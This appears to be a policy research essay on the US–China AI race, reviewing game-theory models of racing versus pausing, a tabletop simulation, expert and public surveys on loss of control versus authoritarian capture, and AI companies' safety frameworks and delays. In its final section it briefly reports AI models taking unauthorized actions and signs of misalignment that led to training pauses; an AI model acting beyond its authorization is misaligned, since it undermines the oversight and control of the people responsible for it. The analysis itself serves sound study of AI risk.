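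Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety research with China, and this result is a reason to be careful about doing so. But Stafford and colleagues also find that safety gains are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states deploy dangerous technology anyway. America and China are probably closer to high enmity than low. In the model, greater enmity either raises the risk or has no effect.

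### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Both models leave open whether rivals could agree not to build the technology at all. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they could, reasoning from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state racing to build it has to survive three dangers to win: an attack by the losing side, a loss of control during very sudden progress, and a seizure of power at home by whoever runs the winning system.

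Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The table compares their payoffs for one country with the payoffs as the racers see them in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 10 |
| **It races alone** | 4 | 2 |
| **It holds back alone** | 0 | 0 |
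| **Both race** | 2 | 1 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a country should race if its rival does. If the rival holds back, a country in a prisoner's dilemma should still race, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone enforces it. In a trust dilemma it should hold back too, because mutual restraint has a payoff of 10 and racing alone has a payoff of 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate racing alone as no better than mutual restraint, and Katzke and Futerman rate it as much worse.

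Let t be the probability, in a country's estimate, that its rival holds back. With the numbers in the table, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so holding back is better if t is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of 10 given to mutual restraint. If that value were only 3, t would have to be above 50%.

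An example in the same paper is much less encouraging. America is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which America considers as bad as losing control. America therefore builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. If it thought the chance of losing control was 1%, it would need to be more than 99% sure. The table requires so little trust because it treats holding back alone as only slightly worse than a mutual race, while the example treats Chinese dominance as equal to losing control. If dominance were half as bad, and China were certain to keep control of its AI, America would need to be only 80% sure that China will hold back, given the original 10% risk.

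### When one side thinks the danger is small

The trust dilemma also requires that neither country would enjoy racing alone. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, a philosophy teacher works out when that holds. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of losing control and q the probability of losing control. A country that races while its rival holds back expects

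(1 − q) × W − q × D,

compared with 0 if neither builds anything. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint if q is above W ÷ (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race makes no difference here, because a country that races alone can't lose it.

The post presents this as good news, since people who take the danger seriously need not think disaster is likely. But the argument needs both countries to be above the crossover, because one confident government is enough to undo the trust dilemma for both. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and defeat is worth −1. America puts the chance of losing control at 20%, and China puts it at 5%. By China's estimate, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so it will race even if America holds back. America would have held back if China had, but given that China will race,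 holding back is worth −2.6 to America and racing is worth −1.8, so America races too.

Katzke and Futerman have a partial answer. A government that trusts its engineers may still fear that a rival will bomb its data centres before the work is finished. That fear could restore the dilemma if it is strong enough. Their third danger, the concentration of power at home, is a less dependable deterrent because a leader who expects to hold that power may welcome it.

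Another questionable assumption is that defeat and loss of control are equally bad. Katzke and Futerman make it, and so does the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to enforce agreements. The paper concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the model treated defeat as the less bad outcome, states would be somewhat more tempted to break an agreement when loss of control is unlikely, because they would have less to fear from the race that followed. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals take fewer risks when defeat is mild, but in their model somebody always loses. An agreement that stops everyone also spares everyone from defeat, so it is worth less when defeat is mild.

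Even two worried governments would have to check on each other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an exception because a project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. The data centres are visible, but the project is hard to distinguish from civilian AI because companies now sell ever more capable models to the public on the way to superintelligence.

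### Models in which rivals can pause

Researchers have recently built several models of when a pause would last. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − W if it loses without a disaster, and −C if there is a disaster, where W is now the size of the winner's advantage.

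Their payoffs are equivalent to those in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although they describe letting C exceed 1 as a departure from it. Compared with winning, defeat lowers a state's payoff by W and disaster lowers it by 1 + C. Enmity is the ratio of these losses, W ÷ (1 + C), and the older model already covered every value from 0 to 1. The new elements are the all-or-nothing choice and a contest that the weaker state can win by luck.

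The next table shows how bad a disaster must be, as a multiple of how bad defeat is, before a state will pause. The figures come from putting the paper's standard values into its formulas, first for equal states and then for a state that leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing.

| | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pauses if its rival pauses** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
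| **Pauses even if its rival races** | 9.9 | 2.4 | 17.4 |

Equal states race if disaster is less than 2.6 times as bad as defeat, and both pause if it is more than 9.9 times as bad. Between those ratios, they face a trust dilemma. When one state leads and disaster is three times as bad as defeat, the leader pauses whatever happens, but the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion", and it is what worries Americans who oppose a unilateral pause. If disaster is five times as bad, the laggard pauses once it sees the leader do so.

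This gives a leader a stronger case for restraint than the usual race argument allows, but only if its rival also thinks disaster is much worse than defeat. A larger role for luck also favors restraint. When the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, the threshold at which equal states pause unconditionally falls from 9.9 to 3.2, because neither can count on a sprint to decide the race.

When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely, so the "moratorium" looks more like slow, perfectly careful development than a ban. Each state also chooses only once, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would unfold over time.

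*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race over time, in response to Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. In the behaviour the paper studies, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level both pause if they are not too far beyond what is safe, but race if they are further beyond it.

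The most worrying result is that firms that have already gone too far see little reason to stop, presumably because the model assumes that each further step beyond safety adds no more danger than the one before, and often less. If that assumption is right, a pause is easier to sustain early, and a leader's pause, like the one Anthropic announced, doesn't depend on its competitors pausing too. The leader stops because it is ahead, and it can expect them to use the time to catch up.

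Two reports from RAND, an American research institute, reach compatible conclusions with simpler methods. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

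The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share assumptions. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both countries have the same beliefs about the risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but they exclude the case in which one government is confident and the other is afraid, which is where the trust dilemma breaks down.

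### Forty-three simulated races

Role-play exercises, unlike game models, do not assume that governments calculate. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe one such tabletop exercise, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Three of them helped design it and ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team commits to up to two policies it has invented and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart before learning what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret. Teams have scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology on the chart is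 AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and about half took place in Britain. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 games. The findings are mainly the shared recollections of three people who wrote the rules and judged the results, so we can't use them to estimate probabilities. They are more useful as a list of ways a race can go wrong.

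Theft was among the most common events, and teams stole model weights and research secrets in every phase. A team that had done well for hours could discover near the end that its rival had stolen everything. Companies usually sided with their own governments. They stressed the importance of safety to both governments but often neglected it themselves. Several teams often reached the final technology on the same turn, so each had to roll for safety, and one bad roll could spoil the result for everyone.

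Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the final technology together. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team with the finished AI a chance to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, but no team took it. Games tended to go better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached human-level AI.

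The players' refusal to delay should count as some evidence of how real executives would act, since many of the players knew the risks well. But players know that the game is about to end and that nobody will die if they roll badly, while real executives have more to lose and perhaps more to gain.

Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as diligent about safety as the American one, and more consistent, partly because American elections kept upsetting earlier agreements. When China won, it had often reduced the safety risks as far as the game allowed. The companies were the most careless. This is evidence about how mostly Western players imagine China, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say those players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Still, it shows that people familiar with the subject can easily imagine a careful China, though the race argument often assumes a reckless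 one.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind went to war to stop the leader from deploying its AI, sometimes after the leader had done a great deal of safety work. Safety work can keep an AI from escaping control, which would threaten both sides, but an AI that reliably serves one side still threatens the other. A Chinese team that expected American AI to lock in American values had no reason to find good alignment reassuring. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that chooses total safety removes the danger, but in these games total safety removed only the danger of losing control and could worsen a rival's fear of domination.

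The facilitators became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now think mutual guarantees of this kind are often necessary for a good outcome. Aschenbrenner's plan to promise China non-interference is a version of the same idea. However, the winner could break its promise as soon as it had won. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the guarantee would have to be built into the AI itself and that the rival would have to be allowed to check it. That would mean letting foreign inspectors examine a country's most secret technology before it is finished.

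## Surveys of experts and the public

Game models take the level of danger from AI as an input, and some modellers, including Roussel and colleagues, base it on surveys. Survey figures are opinions, because no one has yet lost control of a superintelligence and no dictator has yet owned one. They also depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

### A panel of 272 experts

The most direct comparison of the two risks comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research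 on AI risk. The researchers found them through direct invitations, participants' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

The study covered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as "authoritarian lock-in". Experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe.

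| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards | Panellists with relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| **Power centralization** | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| **Misaligned AI** | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| **Competitive dynamics (AI races)** | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

Misaligned AI is the category closest to loss of control, because "dangerous capabilities" also covers people who use AI to build weapons. Power centralization is closest to authoritarian capture, but its definition includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of rich companies rather than dictators.

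The gap between power centralization and misaligned AI is about one percentage point, far too small to be meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and even the larger gap between dangerous capabilities and power centralization could easily be due to chance. The interval describes only the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts differed much more. If all 80 experts answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 29 points. With an average of 18%, this suggests that many experts gave figures near zero and a few gave very high ones.

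The two averages also come from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Another question, open to all the experts, asked which three risks worried them most. Power centralization was among the three for 23.5% of experts and dangerous capabilities for 21.6%, again nearly a tie.

The study can't show which outcome would be worse because its top category, "catastrophic," includes a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong in the same category as outcomes that kill more than 100 million people.

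Experts estimated that safeguards would cut the risk from misaligned AI nearly in half and the risk from power centralization by about two fifths. They imagined organisations and governments in general making an effort, and did not estimate what would happen if America took precautions and China did not. So even if safeguards amount to slowing down, these estimates do not show that America could slow down alone without trading one risk for the other.

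### What AI researchers thought in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, before most of the systems that now worry people existed. One group of 1,321 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high probabilities.

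Another group gave a median of 10% on a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The two groups' medians make little sense together, since failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the most likely explanation is that describing a specific way for things to go wrong made disaster seem more probable.

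Grace and colleagues found that 73% of the researchers thought the use of AI by authoritarian rulers to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they did not ask how probable authoritarian rule was. The result does not show that capture is the larger risk, because a researcher could be extremely concerned about surveillance that already exists while giving a permanent world dictatorship a chance of one in a thousand.

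### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the May and June 2026 round, which asked about both kinds of danger.

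The catastrophe question concerned an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the difference is that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

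The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. The median expert expects little change overall, but sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid.

The 25% and the 5% are estimates for different kinds of events, so they don't show that capture is five times as likely as loss of control. A country could become authoritarian by 2040 for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could be a democracy again by 2060. The catastrophe question requires a much more severe outcome, more than 800 million deaths. It excludes an AI takeover that spares most people but includes disasters in which people use AI as a weapon.

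Still, these are among the few forecasts that depend on the speed of AI progress. They suggest that rapid progress makes a deadly catastrophe more likely and gives democracies more reason to fear authoritarian rule at home. They do not cover the main argument for racing, which is that a foreign autocracy might develop advanced AI first, because rapid progress could occur whether America or China won the race.

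Forecasting panels also differ from one another. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and at most 25% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 17% to 22% to each of several separate risks by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 1 million. The Delphi categories overlap and include harms to democracy and privacy, which may explain part of the difference, but the panel's members still seem considerably more pessimistic.

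### Polls that pose the trade itself

Pollsters have asked Americans about versions of the race decision, and the answers change with how the question describes the drawbacks of caution. Gallup and the Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked about safety rules and speed in general. Fox News mentioned China to registered voters in December 2025. An April 2026 survey in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also included the possibility that stricter rules would make America lose its lead, as did a September 2026 Politico poll quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June only how important it was for America to lead.

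| Poll | What people considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Gallup** | Keeping safety rules, or developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| **Axios** | Getting AI right the first time, or faster breakthroughs with mistakes | 77% for getting it right, 23% for speed |
| **Fox News** | Taking care, or moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
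| **Change Research** | Stricter rules, even if America may lose its lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| **Politico, quoted by Goddard** | Slowing down and potentially falling behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
| **Pew Research Center** | America's lead alone | 43% call it extremely or very important, 22% not too or not at all |

Mentioning China seems to make little difference by itself. Fox News got almost the same result as Axios, perhaps because its question stated no downside to the careful option, so voters could choose it while assuming the US would stay ahead. The Politico question ruled out that assumption, and the large majority for caution disappeared. Change Research still found a majority after stating the downside, but it asked about rules, which may sound less drastic than slowing down.

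Support for a U.S. lead in AI looks much higher when a question doesn't mention safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a majority in favor of it. This is consistent with the Gallup result, since people can want both safety rules and the lead. But politicians on either side of the race debate can cite a genuine poll to support their position.

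These polls don't cleanly test the effect of wording, because they also differ in date and sample. A better test would give each version to a random half of the same sample. Answers also differed by party. Among Republicans, 54% told Pew Research Center that leading in AI was important, compared with 34% of Democrats, and Trump's voters in the Politico poll were especially keen to stay ahead.

Some of the most lopsided results come from groups that campaign for regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Gallup also found that the public is cautious, so the caution is not just a product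 of who sponsored the polls. But a campaigning group chooses which alternatives its poll offers, and it has little reason to include one that might be more popular than the policy it supports.

### Pace and survival in autumn 2026

Polls in September 2026 found widespread unease after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

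The same poll asked people to rate the government's priorities. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Because people rated each goal separately, they didn't have to choose between them or say what they would give up.

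Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is higher than the 64% who had told AP-NORC shortly before that AI was moving too fast. The extra option for going slower may have drawn in people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right.

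Another September poll, reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), found that only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. So the share of Americans who want a slower pace could be anywhere from half to three quarters, depending on how pollsters ask and whom they count.

Quinnipiac also came close to asking the public which risk is larger. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). But the 52% includes people who fear terrorists, criminals or their own government as well as those who fear Beijing, and some of them would probably want AI development to slow down because of those fears.

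Public concern can't be converted into a probability either. In the Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but someone could agree with that whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%.

### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Survey results on AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved a great deal between the surveys, but people who attend an event on this subject are presumably also more worried about it than most.

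The Delphi study has a milder version of the same problem. Of the 826 experts whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, only 20% completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. About 79% of the panellists who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and 8% from Asia. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Chinese experts see the race, even though America's best choice depends partly on what those experts tell their government.

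Risk estimates from mainstream AI researchers are hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Some of their low estimates may reflect careful thought, while others may come from people who had barely considered the question. Safety specialists have considered it, but many entered the field because they were already worried, so surveys of them may overstate how concerned experts are in general.

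Experts also tend to worry about the risks their own field studies. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The experts' top concerns included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments that should regulate them. Nearly 70% expected AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035.

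Experts also tend to expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

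Underestimating how fast AI capabilities will improve is different from underestimating the danger. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But expectations about progress affect estimates of risk. Suppose that slow and rapid progress, as the forecasting panel defines them, were the only possibilities. Someone who thought them equally likely would put the chance of a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%, halfway between 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If recent progress made that person 80% confident in the rapid case, the estimate should rise to 8.4%. The same evidence should also raise their estimate of democratic backsliding, so it doesn't settle which risk deserves more weight.

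### The questions a race decision needs

The break-even ratio depends on how much racing changes each probability, and almost no survey measures this. A useful survey would ask each person to estimate the chances of loss of control and of authoritarian capture, both if America races and if it slows down. It would also need to specify how long the slowdown lasts and whether China joins in. The same people should give all four estimates, because beliefs about the two risks tend to cluster and separate averages would hide that.

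Surveys need to ask about severity separately from likelihood. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) does this with one slider for how likely an outcome is and another for how great its impact would be. But its "dystopia" item describes an AI that overthrows the world's governments and then imposes surveillance, poverty or a ban on religion. This combines loss of control with oppressive rule, so even a precise answer would not help someone weigh one against the other. The impact slider also stops at "catastrophic", so respondents cannot say that one catastrophe is ten times as bad as another.

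Permanent dictatorship is particularly hard to write forecasting questions about, because nobody can check in 2050 whether a regime will last forever. The organisers of one earlier forecasting project wanted to count an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, but they could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether one had occurred. Forecasting questions therefore tend to measure deaths, such as whether a tenth of humanity has died, which can be checked. This makes the harm of loss of control easier to capture than the harm of a stable autocracy.

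Public polls have a similar gap. One voter who wants to slow AI development may think America would keep its lead anyway, while another may expect America to lose it and accept that for the sake of safety. Both would give the same answer, but only the first would change sides on learning that the delay would put China ahead.

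## What AI developers and their systems have done under competition

AI companies are already racing, so we can compare their conduct with the claim that racing makes loss of control more likely. That claim holds only if competition makes developers take fewer precautions and skipping those precautions makes their systems more dangerous. Either could be true without the other. A company might skip tests that would have found nothing, or take every known precaution and still lose control of a model that nobody knew how to align.

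### Promises about careless rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a set of voluntary rules about which precautions models need as they become more dangerous. Both frameworks now allow each company to take fewer precautions if a rival is careless.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

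Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

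Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, gives a fuller reason for dropping the company's pledge. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely, so it dropped the pledge in anticipation of careless rivals. Its remaining promises depend on what competitors do.

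| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| **All close competitors have strong safeguards** | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| **A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
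| **A close competitor has weak safeguards** | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer |

The last row describes the race that people worry about. The promises to delay also apply only to AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The promises therefore matter now, but Anthropic would struggle to show a clear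 lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Both companies leave room for an argument about marginal risk, which is that one more weakly guarded model adds little danger when a rival has already released one. This is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless supplier. It is much weaker for misalignment, because each system is another chance for something to go wrong. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is

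1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Anthropic limits its own use of the marginal risk argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Other evidence about the frameworks is less clear. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a security breach and signs that its Astra model was nearing a critical level of hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This suggests that incidents can push companies towards caution. A month earlier, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), so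 the report is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

### What developers would do if everyone had to

Anthropic has published something close to a description of how it would act without rivals. Its policy lists, in two columns, what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plan when it comes to AI that can automate research. It thinks every developer of such AI should be able to argue strongly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor insiders, up to the company's chief executive, could steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Its own, more modest plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment systematically. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide standard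 unilaterally.

The waiting period that Anthropic announced on November 30 shows a similar gap. In the same essay, Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed that the law should stop all developers from using a much more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that time. Amodei acknowledged that this is significantly shorter than the period he had called for (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

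This is some of the best evidence that competition reduces precaution, because it compares two choices by the same person about the same measure. The effect could still be smaller than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic calls the 14-day period an experiment and may lengthen it. A company also risks little by proposing strict rules while no law makes it follow them. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who complains that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

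People inside the companies also say that competition is too strong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but said the company was trying its best. Their opinions are informed, but none of the three identified a particular test that a company skipped.

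### Precautions that companies took anyway

Anthropic's six-week training delay is evidence that competition does not always defeat caution. The company had already dropped its promise to pause, and it delayed alone, without an incident forcing it to.

Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). After its models took unauthorised actions in the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before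 returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

OpenAI made sacrifices as well. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold while the company studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models at work, which added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

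Most of these steps came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence that companies react to danger than that they anticipate it. Fortune reported that some people in the industry credited the summer's training pauses to the open letter from employees. One popular AI commentator called the pauses a possible success story and added, "Next time let's do it proactively." Anthropic's November delay was closer to proactive than any earlier step.

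Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model suggests the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so a later training run can use whatever Anthropic has learned in the meantime. The 14-day wait should matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

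Both views could be right, because a company may lose customers to a rival's newer model even when its own research has barely slowed. If Lifland's estimate is right, the delay is worthwhile for safety, because Anthropic gains six weeks to protect one model while giving foreign rivals very little chance to catch up. But the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept one that made it lose its place at the front.

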